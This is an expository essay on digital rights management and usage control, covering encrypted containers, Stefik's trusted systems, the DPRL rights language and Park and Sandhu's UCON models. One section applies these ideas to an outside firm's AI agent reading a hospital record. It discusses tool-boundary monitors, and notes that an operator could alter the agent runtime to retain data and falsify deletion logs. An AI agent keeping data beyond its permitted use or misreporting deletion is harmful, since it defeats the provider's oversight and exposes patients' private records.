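# Digital rights management, usage control and the trusted-client problem

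## Controlling data after it has been handed over

Usage control is the attempt to govern what a recipient does with data after receiving it. Its best-known form is digital rights management (DRM), technology that tries to enforce a provider's rules on how customers use its content. The music and film industries pressed for DRM in the 1990s, when they feared that buyers would copy digital files freely over the internet. Streaming has since taken over much of that market, but *Copyright and DRM* (Ross Anderson, 2020) lists e-books, songs on the iPhone and Netflix videos in the browser among the remaining uses of DRM.

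The problem of controlling data after handing it over also arises outside entertainment. Computer scientists in the 1970s were already discussing the case of a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser and does not want them to reach a firm that compiles mailing lists. Mark Stamp, who spent two years developing a DRM product, describes DRM as an attempt to keep "remote control" over content. In *Digital Rights Management*, he names medical records as another use for it, since the law severely punishes their unauthorised disclosure. Companies that exchange data with business partners have a similar difficulty. IDSA's *Data Usage Control Technologies* (2020) points out that once a partner has access, it can alter, copy and pass on the data at will.

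All these cases involve a provider, who supplies data or a service and sets the rules for its use, and an operator, who runs the device or software on which those rules must hold. In a music sale, the shop is the provider and the buyer with a laptop is the operator. Most problems with usage control arise because the operator can inspect the device's memory, replace its programs and set back its clock.

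### Access control and the song sold for five plays

Access control, the older discipline, determines who may access which data, often through a list attached to each file naming the people who may open it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authorising someone as granting that person access to certain information.

The component that does the checking is the reference monitor, a concept that security engineers credit to James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), prepared for the US Air Force. When a person or program tries to reach data, the monitor checks the attempt against the policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor must run on every attempt and resist tampering, because a user who can bypass or rewrite it can ignore the policy.

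Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Towards Usage Control Models*, distinguish a server-side monitor, which runs on the provider's system, from a client-side monitor, which runs on the recipient's system and acts for the provider. Traditional access control relies on the server-side monitor. For example, a bank's computer checks who is asking for a statement and then sends it. The customer may save the statement and even edit it. The bank does not need to prevent this, because the account itself stays at the bank.

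A shop that sells a song for five plays cares what the buyer does with the file after the sale. The buyer pays, the monitor on the shop's server confirms the payment, and the server sends the file. Access control has worked so far, but the file is now on the buyer's disk. When the buyer plays it a sixth time, the laptop reads the disk and sends the shop no request, so the shop's monitor has nothing to check. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing* (2025), a work on access and usage control, observes that an access control system enforces its policy once, directly before use, and gives the administrator no control over what follows.

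Newer schemes for sharing data between organisations have the same limit. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes a prototype that replaces the access rules of Solid, a system of data stores on the web, with usage policies in a standard notation. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data Based Trusted Data* (2026) presents a design for vocational education that aims to let providers keep effective constraints on their data after sharing it. Its enforcement engine checks every request automatically, and for joint modelling the checks extend into the computing environment. However, checking requests does not control a copy that the recipient already holds and can open without making a request.

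The shop can avoid the problem by keeping the song on its server and streaming it, so that every play is a new request. If the buyer is to have the file, the shop must send a monitor along with it. In the usual arrangement, as Ross Anderson describes it, the shop encrypts the song and issues a separate licence. The licence contains the song's key, encrypted under a key unique to the user, and a statement of what the user may do, written in a machine-readable rights language. The player program opens the licence, reads the statement, decrypts the song and plays it. For a five-play licence, it must also count the plays and stop after the fifth.

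Such a player is a trusted client, a program or device in the recipient's hands that the provider relies on to restrict the recipient. "Trusted" here means only that the shop depends on the player, whether or not the player is trustworthy. The shop needs such a program because it does not trust the buyer. Anderson notes that hobbyists removed the calls to copy-protection routines from protected software using a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a program as it runs.

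### Why ordinary encryption does not solve the problem

Encryption already protects much of what travels over open networks, so it seems a natural remedy. In the textbook case, Alice sends Bob a message while Carol listens in. Carol may have the scrambled text and know how the cipher works, but she cannot read the message without the key. Alice and Bob both want to keep her out, so Bob has good reason to guard the key.

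In DRM, the attacker is the recipient, Bob, rather than an eavesdropper, Carol. Doctorow (2004) made this argument to Microsoft's researchers in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, while he was working for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group. In his example, Alice sells Bob a film on DVD but wants to stop him from copying it. Bob has no reason to buy the disc if his player cannot unscramble it, so Alice has to give him the scrambled film, the cipher and the key.

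A year later, in *drm talk for hp research* (2005), Doctorow used the example of a credit card number to draw the contrast. Encryption hides the number from eavesdroppers while it travels to an online shop, but does not restrict what the shop does with it afterwards. Stamp makes the same distinction and uses the term "persistent protection" for what DRM must provide beyond secure delivery, which is protection that stays with the content and guards it from the intended recipient.

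Doctorow concluded that all DRM systems fail, usually within minutes or days. He gave no count of systems to support those times, and his argument is incomplete, because the owner of a player still has to extract the key inside it. DRM makers have tried to make this difficult by hiding keys in obfuscated code or in chips, although the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in 2000 that client software of this kind stops average users but never skilled ones. Doctorow's argument does establish that DRM lacks the usual guarantee of cryptography. That guarantee depends on the attacker not having the key, and in DRM the attacker owns the machine that uses it.

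Even if the key is perfectly hidden, Bob has to hear the song or read the page, so he can record what he hears or sees. *Achieving Accountability with Distributed Data Usage Control Technology* (Pretschner, 2014) gives the example of photographing a screen. It adds that watermarks or special monitors can sometimes help, but that protection becomes harder once data leave the digital realm.

Some newer cryptography limits what a key can do. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes a hospital that gives an analytics firm a key to compute infection rates, but the key opens every patient record. Functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of a chosen calculation, could let the firm learn the rates without reading any records, within the method's known limits. This works only if the recipient needs a result computed from the data. A listener needs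 the song itself, and the encryption does not control plaintext after its release.

### Preventing a forbidden use, detecting it and making it costly

People who disagree about whether usage control works often judge it by different aims. A provider may want to prevent a forbidden use, detect it afterwards, or make it difficult enough that few people will try.

Prevention is the most demanding aim. Mittal and Thakkar call it confinement when the forbidden operation is computationally infeasible, so that nobody has to trust a monitor, and mediation when a trusted component refuses the operation. Under mediation, for instance, a certificate may list the uses its owner intends for a key, but the key itself can perform any operation. Anyone who bypasses the component that reads the list can therefore use the key without restriction. The five-play rule also depends on mediation, since it holds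 only while the player keeps counting plays.

A detection system may let a breach happen but aims to record it. Pretschner relates the choice between prevention and detection to trust and value. Sellers of a 99-cent song use prevention because they assume they cannot trust the buyer. Parties to an outsourcing contract or a non-disclosure agreement already trust each other to some extent and can rely on detection. Both approaches use largely the same software. One component judges whether an event breaks the policy, and another blocks, alters or logs it. Software that can observe a violation can therefore often stop it too, but not always. Many programs crash if a monitor blocks their calls to the operating system, because they were not written to handle a refusal.

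A measure can also deter misbehaviour without making it impossible. Ross Anderson recalls a stock-control system from 1981 that displayed a fault number every few months and told the customer to phone technical support, who checked the licence before giving out a password. A customer who understood the scheme could have defeated it easily, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and called the office. Other vendors put the registered user's name on the screen, which discouraged honest users from giving copies to colleagues but did not stop a pirate from using a false name. In 1969, IBM decided against technical copy protection altogether and relied on the law, because it judged that such measures would burden customers without stopping clever thieves.

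Defenders of DRM also often fall back on the argument that it only has to make copying harder for average people, and they compare it to a speed bump. Doctorow replied that an average person needs no skill to get past it, only a search engine and a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked. His reply is strong for a hit song, because every buyer receives the same recording and one unlocked copy serves them all, but it is weaker for a document that almost nobody is looking for.

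### The hospital record and the outside firm's agent

The recipient of data can also be an AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines the kind of agent now in commercial use as a large language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through the available tools and observe the outcome. The agent runtime, the software that runs such an agent, calls the model, holds the context (the text the model works from) and the agent's credentials, and executes the agent's tool calls, such as a database query or an email. The tool boundary is where a request from the agent reaches a service or data store outside it.

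Suppose a hospital hires an outside firm to check whether a patient's treatment followed a clinical guideline. The firm's agent may read the patient's record on the condition that it uses the record only for this task, sends one report to the hospital and then deletes the record. The hospital is the provider and the firm is the operator.

When the agent's request reaches the hospital's record system, a server-side monitor at the tool boundary can check the firm's credentials, the patient's name and the stated task, and it can refuse access to every other record. If the request passes, the system returns the record as text. The runtime adds the text to the context and sends it to the model, which may run on a third company's servers. The model drafts a report, and the runtime sends it. The hospital's monitor checks only the request, so it cannot track the copies of the record that may by then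 be in the context, in the runtime's logs and with the company that hosts the model.

Each part of the condition raises its own difficulty:

- **One task.** A monitor can observe operations and cannot observe reasons. Mittal and Thakkar note that a decryption may serve analytics or the re-identification of patients, depending on what happens to the plaintext afterwards.
- **One report.** This is a consumable right, a permission that runs out with use, like the five plays of the song. Someone has to keep the count, and the firm must not be able to reset it.
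- **Deletion.** This is an obligation, something the recipient must do as a condition of use. Pretschner points out that "deletion" may mean removing a file's entry from the disk's index, overwriting the file, destroying the key to an encrypted copy or clearing the archive tapes as well.

Deletion is harder still because data change form as programs handle them. TUM's *Overview* of research on distributed usage control gives the example of a picture from the internet, which exists on one computer as network packets, a browser object, pixels on the screen and a file in the cache. The agent can also paraphrase data, so a summary in its notes can repeat the diagnosis without sharing a sentence with the record. A search for copies of the file would miss that summary.

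The hospital does have advantages over the record shop. It knows the firm by name and has a contract with it, whereas the shop sells to strangers. It also has more to lose, since a disclosed diagnosis stays disclosed. The same three aims look different in the two cases:

| Aim | Song sold for five plays | Record read by the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The player refuses a sixth play | The runtime blocks a second report and any unrelated use |
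| Detect | The player sends the shop a log of plays | The runtime sends the hospital a log of reads, reports and deletions |
| Make costly | Removing the counter takes skill and time | The contract provides for damages, and a leak could cost the firm other clients |

Prevention and detection both depend here on software that the firm itself runs. The firm could change the runtime to keep a copy of the data, and change the log to show a deletion that never happened. Damages do not depend directly on the runtime, but the hospital can claim them only for a breach it discovers. Pretschner considers it feasible to protect monitoring software where the user lacks root privileges (full administrative control of the machine), as on a company-owned device. Where the user has root privileges, he turns to tamper-proof hardware or, with weaker guarantees, disguised code. The second case will normally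 apply to the firm that runs the agent, because it has full control of its own servers.

Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware or its host about which code it loaded, might let the hospital check the runtime from a distance. The hospital could also keep the record on its own systems and let the agent query it, or accept the firm's word and rely on the contract. The choice depends on what makes the condition hold when the firm runs the agent, the same kind of question record companies faced with every song they sold.

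## How early rights systems attached rules to content

Ryoichi Mori, a Japanese computer scientist, proposed superdistribution in 1983. People would be free to copy content and pass it on, because it would open only on machines with special software that metered and controlled its use. Park (2001), in *Digital Rights Management and Beyond*, names superdistribution as the origin of DRM and points out that it treats copying as marketing. A reader who sends an e-book to a friend has found the publisher a possible customer, who already has the file and needs only permission to open it.

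The publisher can therefore deliver the content in the cheapest way and guard only the key. An encrypted film can go out by satellite, cable or CD-ROM to millions of people who have not paid for it. Those who decide to buy it need only a brief exchange with a licensing service.

### Encrypted containers

Companies turned this idea into products in the 1990s. InterTrust introduced a container for digital content, the DigiBox, in 1995. In April of the same year, IBM began using its own version, the Cryptolope (short for "cryptographic envelope"), in its infoMarket service. Kohl, Lotspiech and Kaplan (1997), in *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users*, mention DigiBox as a technology of the same kind and describe what a Cryptolope contained:

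- a description of the content in plain text, to help a reader decide whether to buy
- the content itself, in encrypted parts that each have their own key
- a file of these part keys, encrypted under a master key that the reader does not have
- the terms and conditions of use
- instructions for watermarks, which are identifying marks in the content
- a manifest that lists every component with a checksum, so that the reader's software can detect any change
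- digital certificates, which identify the parties

When a reader buys one chapter of a book, the reader's software sends the encrypted key for that chapter and the reader's public key to a clearing house, a service that sells keys for the publisher. The clearing house checks that the reader has met the conditions, decrypts the chapter key with the master key, encrypts it again under the reader's public key and returns it. Only the reader's private key can decrypt the returned chapter key, which the software then uses to open the chapter.

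After the sale, the publisher depends on the viewer program on the reader's computer. Kohl and colleagues expected the main attacks to come from legitimate customers who passed on more than their terms allowed. They wanted a tamper-resistant viewer and recommended watermarks to trace leaked copies.

A Cryptolope also gave the reader some protection against the publisher, because its signed terms stayed with the document. A website, by contrast, can change its copyright terms after a customer has agreed to them.

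Park sorts these systems by whether they build the rules into the player program, bind them to each piece of content or put them in a separate file. Rules in the program or the content work without a network connection, but the provider cannot change them for a copy the recipient has already stored. With a separate file, the provider can change a customer's rights later, but the customer's machine must connect at least once. Park classes both InterTrust's system and Cryptolopes as designs with separate rules. IBM's envelope does contain terms, but a Cryptolope does not open until the clearing house sends a separate licence message.

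### Stefik's trusted systems

In *Shifting the Possible* (1997), Mark Stefik of PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, planned a market around machines that enforce publishers' rules. He defined a trusted system as one that people can rely on to follow certain rules, which for digital works cover terms, conditions and fees. A trusted system in a customer's home is a trusted client. If the owner of a trusted system asks for a copy without having the right to make one, the system shows an error message.

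Before a shop's system sends a book to a customer's system, it has to establish that the other machine is a trusted system too. Stefik describes the exchange in these steps:

1. The customer's system sends a certificate that a well-known registry has encrypted with its own private key. The shop's system decrypts it with the registry's public key, which shows that the certificate is genuine, and finds the customer system's public key inside.
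2. An impostor could have copied the certificate from the network. The shop's system therefore makes up a random one-time message, a nonce, and encrypts it with the customer system's public key.
3. The customer's system decrypts the nonce with its private key and sends it back. A machine with only a stolen certificate cannot do this.
4. Further messages set up temporary keys for the rest of the session. The two systems also establish each other's security level and billing method.

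This exchange proves that the other machine holds the private key of a certified system, but not that it still runs the software the registry certified. If an owner extracts the key, or changes the software and leaves the key in place, the machine still passes the test.

Once the two systems have accepted each other, one can copy or transfer the book to the other. A copy puts a new usable version on the receiving system and keeps the original. A transfer creates a new version but deletes the original, so the number of usable copies stays the same. Stefik compares a transfer to moving money between bank accounts. If a transfer is interrupted, the receiving system deletes its partial copy, the sending system makes the original usable again, and both report the failure.

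A loan follows the same principle. When Larry lends Bob a book for a week, Larry's machine marks his own copy as unusable. At the end of the week, Bob's machine disables the loaned copy and Larry's machine makes his usable again. The machines do not need to contact each other at that point, because each has a clock.

Stefik's colleagues at PARC objected that his scheme did not allow for backups. Ordinary backups would have undermined it, since an owner could back up a book, sell the original, restore the backup and sell the book again. To prevent this, Stefik proposed encrypted backups that the owner could use only by exercising a separate right to restore them. The publisher might include three free restorations and then require the machine to get permission from a server, which could refuse if it received too many requests for the same copy.

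Payment worked either online or offline. An online system contacted the seller and a financial clearing house at each purchase. An offline system recorded charges in secure storage, for example on a smart card, and reported them once per billing period. Publishers could also issue digital tickets for prepaid uses, and the machine "punched" each ticket so that the customer could not reuse it.

Printing was a problem because paper leaves the system's control. According to Stefik, some publishers refused to sell long documents online for this reason. His trusted printer would receive the document in encrypted form, check the right to print, log the charge and watermark the pages. Visible marks would remind readers of the copyright. Hidden marks, such as those in the spacing of words and lines, would help trace a photocopy to the person who printed the original.

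### Security levels and plans for failure

Stefik expected some machines to be more secure than others. Xerox's *The Digital Property Rights Language* (1998), the manual for the rights language (DPRL) that accompanied his design, describes how a publisher can set minimum scores on several scales, such as physical security and the security of the operating system's core, or kernel. A machine must reach the minimum on every scale. If a book requires 4 for physical security and 5 for the kernel, a machine with scores of 6 and 4 fails despite its higher physical security score. The scores come from a certificate, so their reliability depends on the inspection behind it.

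Stefik also accepted that people would keep recording what they could see or hear. He argued that such copies lose quality, and that trusted systems prevent large-scale copying of perfect digital originals.

He proposed an institution, the Digital Property Trust, to deal with machines that failed. It would certify trusted systems, circulate lists of compromised machines and arrange insurance. He gave the example of a book that passes through systems from several manufacturers until one system releases it without payment and a customer begins to give it away. A small premium on every transaction would cover the publisher's loss, and the premium would rise with the risk. The manual adds certificates that expire, so that a compromised machine does not stay certified indefinitely.

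Insurance suits a book, where the publisher's loss is mainly money, better than it would suit the hospital's patient record.

### One licence, clause by clause

Publishers were meant to choose rights and prices on a screen, and a program would then write the DPRL text for machines to read. Earlier versions looked like the programming language Lisp, and the 1998 version used XML, a general format for structured text. A clause that sets a price of five dollars per copy reads `<Copy><Fee><Monetary><PerUse value="5"/></Monetary></Fee></Copy>`.

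The manual includes a complete licence for an invented e-book, *The Moby Dog Story*. The table lists each clause and what it requires the machines to do.

| Clause | Terms | What the machines have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Jones Publishing, identified by a certificate, may change the terms | Reject changes from anyone else |
| Access | Every use requires scores of at least 4 for physical security and 5 for the kernel | Present and check certificates for these scores |
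| Account | All fees go to one account | Record each charge and report it |
| Copy | $5 per copy | Charge the fee and keep the original |
| Transfer | Free | Delete the original after the new version arrives |
| Delete | Free | Remove the book when the owner asks |
| Play | Free | Show the book on the screen |
| Print, with a ticket | One prepaid ticket, on a certified trusted printer | Check the printer's certificate and punch the ticket |
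| Print, for a fee | $10, on the same class of printer | Check the printer's certificate and charge the fee |

A customer with one ticket can print the book once without further payment, and the next printout costs ten dollars. She can read it on screen for as long as she likes, because the licence sets no time limit. But she cannot lend it, quote an extract in a new digital work or make a backup, because DPRL grants only the rights included in a licence, and this one includes none of these.

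The manual also shows a stricter version for a publisher who considers customers' computers too insecure. This version removes the right to read on screen and allows digital copies only between licensed distributors, so the customer gets the book on paper from a trusted printer.

ContentGuard, a rights-management company, later extended DPRL into XrML (Extensible Rights Markup Language) and licensed the specification without royalties. Park also names the later ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language) as a notation for usage rules.

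### A precise rule can still bind nobody

DPRL defines what should happen when a customer copies, lends or prints a book but, according to its manual, does not specify how to secure the machines that carry out these actions. Park makes the same separation, calling the rules a "control set" and the program that applies them a "virtual machine". The virtual machine acts as a client-side monitor, and Park marks it as vulnerable to attack in every design that uses one.

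A customer can alter the reader program on her computer so that it still reads the five-dollar clause correctly but makes the copy without charging her. A more exact clause would not help the publisher, because the clause is already exact and the altered program does not enforce it.

Some rules had no effect even on unaltered machines. If a licence specifies a watermark and the printer cannot make one, DPRL requires the system to ignore that instruction. A publisher who needs the watermark must also require a certified printer and rely on its certificate.

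The designers also left out rules that a machine could not check. DPRL has no right to "play for educational purposes", because a machine cannot determine a user's purpose. A publisher could instead require a certificate that the user is a teacher, but a teacher can also read for pleasure. DPRL could not express the hospital's one-task condition either. The hospital could require only a certificate that the firm is an approved auditor.

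In *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users*, Gladney and Lotspiech (1998) argued that personal computers could not serve as trusted systems. They reported that nobody had built a reliable implementation of DPRL's transfer right. They believed enforcement needed special hardware, because owners could easily bypass or replace software, but that customers would not pay for a part that only restricted them. IBM researchers had designed a security processor for personal computers in the 1980s, at a projected cost of less than ten dollars per machine, but the company's PC divisions refused to include it because it brought the buyer no direct benefit.

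Both men worked for IBM, which had a competing product, Cryptolopes, that Lotspiech had helped describe the year before. Cryptolopes also needed a viewer on the customer's computer, so the criticism applies to part of their own design. They proposed placing most of the trust in libraries and clearing houses, which had contracts and reputations to protect and which individual users outnumbered by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They argued that a publisher could hold such an organisation to its promises but could not make a contract with a machine.

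### The fair-use objection

A trusted system that worked well could also block lawful copying. US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission as fair use, for example when a reviewer quotes a passage. If the owner sues, the reviewer can raise fair use as a defence, and a court decides. A trusted system refuses the copy in advance, so the reviewer never gets to make that defence. Stefik acknowledged the difficulty and thought designers were unlikely to add a button for users who promised that their purpose was fair.

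He replied that automatic billing would turn many of these disputes into questions of price. Asking permission for a small use was often so slow and expensive that people either copied without asking or gave up. With trusted systems, a publisher could collect a very small fee automatically. Competition would also encourage generous terms. One digital newspaper might forbid printing, while another might allow it for articles more than a week old because the printouts would advertise the paper.

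Stefik suggested that the Digital Property Trust issue licences to people with special needs, such as librarians, researchers and teachers. Applicants who showed that they understood copyright and fair use would receive discounts or free use with fewer restrictions. Insurance would cover publishers if a licence holder leaked a work, and watermarks would help trace the leak.

The argument from competition works for a reader who can choose between newspapers. It is much weaker for a critic who wants to quote from a particular book, because another publisher's generous terms do not apply to that book. Special licences would help the critic more, but she would have to apply for a freedom that the law already gives her.

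Gladney and Lotspiech doubted that the objection had a basis in existing law. In their view, fair use was a defence against a claim of infringement and did not oblige an owner to supply a work in a convenient form. A reader who got past the lock might therefore still claim fair use, at least until Congress passed a law against circumvention later in 1998.

Stefik conceded that publishers might form cartels instead of competing. Partly for that reason, he wanted the Digital Property Trust to represent librarians and consumers as well as publishers. When he wrote, no organisation had the authority to act as the trust, and the companies that might have founded it were building up patents on their own incompatible systems.

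## How usage control generalised digital rights management

Stefik designed his trusted systems for publishers who sold copies. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu, computer scientists at George Mason University, thought that providers with nothing to sell needed similar controls. An intelligence service may send an ally a report that it doesn't want passed on, and a company may have to show confidential documents to another firm's lawyers during a merger. In their 2002 paper *Towards Usage Control Models*, Park and Sandhu proposed usage control (UCON) as a single model for three fields that had developed separately: access control, DRM and trust management. Trust management extends access control to strangers, who show a digital credential instead of logging in to an account. A library might admit anyone with a certificate from a university.

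Park and Sandhu sorted these fields by where the reference monitor runs and whether the recipient pays. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Monitor on the provider's system | Monitor on the recipient's system |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid release | A bank shows a customer her statement (access control) | An intelligence service sends a report to an ally |
| Paid release | A shop charges for each song it streams | A shop sells a song for five plays (DRM) |

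Existing work largely neglected the case of the intelligence report. Access control and trust management kept their monitors on the server. DRM products ran theirs on the client, as the report requires, but based their decisions on payment. The hospital record that an outside firm's agent reads falls in the same category as the report, since the firm does not buy the record and the hospital wants its conditions to hold on the firm's machines.

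A provider can also use both a server-side and a client-side monitor. Sandhu and Park (2003), in *Usage Control*, describe an intelligence system whose server removes secret passages before it sends a document to a reader without clearance. The client-side monitor then controls only the use of the remaining text.

### Comparing a buyer's credit with a price

The 2002 model bases access decisions on attributes, which are recorded facts about a person or an object. Its formula for DRM is:

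`R(S,O) = creditCompare(Credit(S), Credit(O + R))`

S is the subject, the person who asks for access, and O is the object, such as an e-book. R(S,O) is the set of rights that the subject receives on the object. Credit(S) is the credit the subject has, and Credit(O + R) is the credit needed to exercise right R on the object. The price depends on both the object and the right, so one book can have several prices. The function creditCompare checks whether the subject has enough credit.

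In the paper's example, a Harry Potter e-book costs $10 with the right to read it and $15 with the right to print it as well. A customer with $12 can therefore buy the right to read the book but not to print it.

The paper's formula for role-based access control, in which permissions depend on a person's job, has the same shape:

`R(S,O) = Constraints(Role(S), Role(O + R))`

A hospital that lets only doctors update a record compares the requester's role with the role required. A bookshop similarly compares a customer's credit with the credit required for a purchase. This similarity is good evidence that access control and DRM can share a model of the initial decision, but it has no bearing on whether they can enforce that decision in the same way.

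The DRM formula also omits payment. It checks that a customer can afford the book but does not take her money, so a customer with $10 would pass the same check every day. The 2002 paper deals separately with limits that change with use, which it calls "dynamic conditions". Its examples include permission to read something five times or print it twice, and a rule that a reader cannot reopen pages she has already read.

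### Counts, meters and logs in the 2004 model

Two years later, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, made such changes part of the access decision. They distinguished immutable attributes, which only an administrator can change, from mutable attributes, which change as a result of use. In simplified notation, a prepaid purchase now takes two lines:

`access requires: credit ≥ price`

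`before use: new credit = old credit − price`

The first line allows access only if the customer has at least the price of the right. The second subtracts that price from her balance before use begins. A customer with $12 who pays $10 to read the book has $2 left and fails the check if she tries to buy it again.

A limit of five plays works the same way. The system stores the number of plays left, requires it to be at least 1 and subtracts 1 at each use. In the 2002 paper, this count was a condition. In the 2004 model, conditions are only facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or system load, and the count is a mutable attribute.

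Metering, or charging by time, changes the attribute at a different moment. If a member of a music service pays by the minute, the system adds the charge for the minutes played to her bill after she stops. If she has paid in advance, it has to subtract credit while the music plays, or she could use more than she has paid for.

Park and Sandhu class sending usage logs and paying monthly bills as global obligations, which they place outside their core model. The core model decides whether to allow or stop the current use, whereas a missing log or payment can affect only later requests. Agreeing to provide a log is a separate obligation. A customer may have to do this before she can listen to a song, and the system can check that she has agreed before the song starts.

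| DRM practice | 2002 paper | 2004 model |
|---|---|---|
| Five plays | Dynamic condition | Mutable attribute, reduced at each use |
| Prepaid credit | Comparison of credit with price | The same comparison, followed by a deduction |
| Charge by the minute | Obligation to accept metered payment | Mutable attribute for the running total; paying the bill is a global obligation |
| Usage log | Obligation to agree to report it | Agreement checked before use; sending the log is a global obligation |

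This treatment of counts went beyond the rights languages of the time. XrML, the successor to Xerox's DPRL, could state that a student may play a file five times. Park and Sandhu objected that XrML relied on the application to keep the usage history and could not express that three plays remain after the student has used two.

The treatment of global obligations suits the hospital less well than a music service, which can refuse next month's songs to a customer who has not sent her log. If the hospital shares one record for one audit and the firm never deletes it, the firm may make no later request that the hospital could refuse.

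### Older rules and other motives

Park and Sandhu themselves traced usage control to DRM. In *Originator Control in Usage Control*, another 2002 paper, they wrote that the concept was originally based on superdistribution. The 2004 paper names the DRM community as a source of inspiration. In an early draft, *Towards an Engineering Framework for Usage Control and Digital Rights Management*, they wrote that the commercial sector knew usage control as DRM, although they regarded usage control as the broader concept. However, their references include several ideas that did not come from the sale of music or books.

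One of these is originator control, a rule that recipients may pass a document on only with its issuer's approval. A directive on American intelligence documents set out the rule in May 1981, two years before Mori proposed superdistribution. If one agency sends another a report under this rule, the second must ask the first before showing it to a third.

Between 1989 and 1992, researchers worked on automating the rule. In their designs, a central authority kept a list of who could open each file, and only the originator could change the permissions. Ordinary file permissions, by contrast, often let someone who receives a file decide who may open the copy. The designs worked only where every reader used a system under the same central authority, so they could not govern a file on another organisation's computers.

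Park and Sandhu tried to remove this limit with components from DRM. Each recipient would run a client-side monitor and need a licence to open the file. Suppose the second agency wants the third to read the report. The originator can license the third agency directly or give the second agency a ticket to issue the licence. The originator can also include a standing permission to license others in the second agency's own licence, but it can then no longer judge each request. Such rules had received little attention in commercial DRM, which Park and Sandhu attributed to a lack of immediate commercial interest.

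Privacy was another motive, as in the 1970s discussion of the taxpayer and the adviser. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) started from the personal data that mobile phones and cars produce. Here the individual is often the provider, and a company is the recipient whose use of the data needs control.

Sometimes the data describe someone who is neither provider nor recipient. Park and Sandhu call this person the "identifiee"; their main example is a patient. They examined PCASSO, an American project that gave access to medical records over the internet. A patient's primary care provider set the record's security level and decided how it could be used and disclosed. The patient could see who had opened the record but had no say in those decisions. Park and Sandhu argued that the right to consent should belong to the patient. Selling a song does not raise this problem,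 because the song contains no private facts about a third person.

Even the idea of limiting how many times a permission can be used had sources outside digital rights management. The 2004 paper cites 1997 work on office procedures in which an employee receives permission to do something a fixed number of times as part of a task. It also mentions the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has read one company's files may not open a competitor's. Enforcing this policy requires a record of past accesses, just as limiting plays on a music player requires a record of past plays.

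Of the three fields that Park and Sandhu combined, only DRM contributed the client-side monitor, which they call a "hallmark" of DRM. DRM also contributed the idea of granting access in return for payment, but this matters less for data that is not sold. Usage control therefore took its mechanism mostly from DRM, but not all of its aims. Intelligence agencies and people concerned with privacy already wanted to restrict what recipients did with data, and DRM offered a way to attempt this on a machine that the provider did not run.

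Later work on privacy also relied on DRM mechanisms. In *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control*, Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues translated their policies into two DRM rights languages so that these mechanisms could enforce them.

### The assumption of a tamper-resistant monitor

The 2002 paper defines a reference monitor as always running and tamper resistant. The provider can work to achieve these properties on a server, because it controls the machine and decides who may administer it. It needs the same properties on a recipient's computer, but the definition provides no way to achieve them there.

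The 2004 paper acknowledges that client-side control needs a trusted base on the client, but it does not cover the design of the monitor. It also requires a trusted source for attributes and a trusted way of changing them, and leaves both to later work. The number of plays remaining is one such attribute. If the laptop's owner can restore an old copy of that number, the plays will never run out, even if the monitor applies the formula correctly each time.

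Park and Sandhu left out these details deliberately, to keep the model separate from its implementation so that researchers could study each problem clearly. The separation is useful, since a limit of five plays means the same thing whether a shop's server or a customer's laptop keeps the count. But a policy that fits the model may have no effect on the recipient's machine, just as a DPRL licence may have none.

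Sandhu and Park acknowledge in their paper on originator control that it is hard to build a monitor that remains trustworthy on a malicious host. They rate client-side monitors as less trustworthy than server-side ones and say that manipulation is easier on a general-purpose computer. They recommend client-side monitors for uses that need less assurance, and suggest that smart cards or other tamper-resistant devices might help.

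This recommendation conflicts with the plan to extend DRM to unpaid data. In an early draft, Park and Sandhu call some leakage acceptable or even desirable in paid distribution, since leaked copies can attract customers, but unacceptable in unpaid distribution, where the purpose is to limit who receives the data. They add that tolerance for leaks falls as the audience shrinks. A music file may go to between one million and a hundred million recipients, while an intelligence report or business document may go to a few hundred at most.

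Proposals for usage control thus extended a monitor from digital rights management, where sellers could tolerate some leaks, to data whose providers could not tolerate them. Having fewer recipients does help, because a provider can choose them, sign contracts with them and perhaps supply their equipment. According to the draft, customising client machines is relatively easy within one organisation but hard outside it. The hospital would face this difficulty with the firm that audits its records, which is a separate organisation and runs its own servers.

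### Reverse usage control

Monitoring a recipient produces new data about them. When Alice plays a song under a pay-per-play licence, the player creates a log of what she heard and a record of her payment. The 2002 paper calls these derivative objects and proposes "reverse UCON" to control their use. Alice is now the provider of the log as well as the person it describes, and the distributor is the recipient. She might, for example, have the right to delete her identity from the log.

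Park and Sandhu list what a system would need to protect her:

- a way to see which records a use will create
- a way to refuse those records, perhaps by giving up some of the use
- a way to remove her identity or release only combined figures
- a way to monitor what the distributor does with the records

The last of these creates yet another log, which may need controls of its own.

Alice now has the same problem the distributor had with her, because her rules have to hold on someone else's computers. Park and Sandhu concede that one party will probably run any usage control system, and that it is hard to guarantee adequate controls for the others. A third party could run the system for everyone. They conclude that, in both cases, reverse usage control needs legal enforcement or a voluntary commitment from whoever develops or manages the system.

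This concession applies well beyond music logs. When the auditing firm runs the agent, the hospital is the provider and the patient is the identifiee, and both depend on controls that the firm operates. If the hospital demands full logs from the runtime, the firm may object that the logs reveal its methods or its work for other clients.

### Enforceable and observable duties

Pretschner, Hilty and Basin studied what a provider can do about duties it cannot enforce. They separate provisions, which a provider can check before it releases data, from obligations, which concern what the recipient does afterwards. A hospital sending a record to a firm can first check a provision, such as the firm's signature on a contract. If the firm also promises to delete the record, which is an obligation, the hospital has to release the record before it can know whether the firm will keep the promise.

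The group's policy language classifies "play movie M at most 5 times" as an obligation, while Park and Sandhu treat the same limit first as a condition and then as an attribute. However it is classified, the limit needs a client-side monitor.

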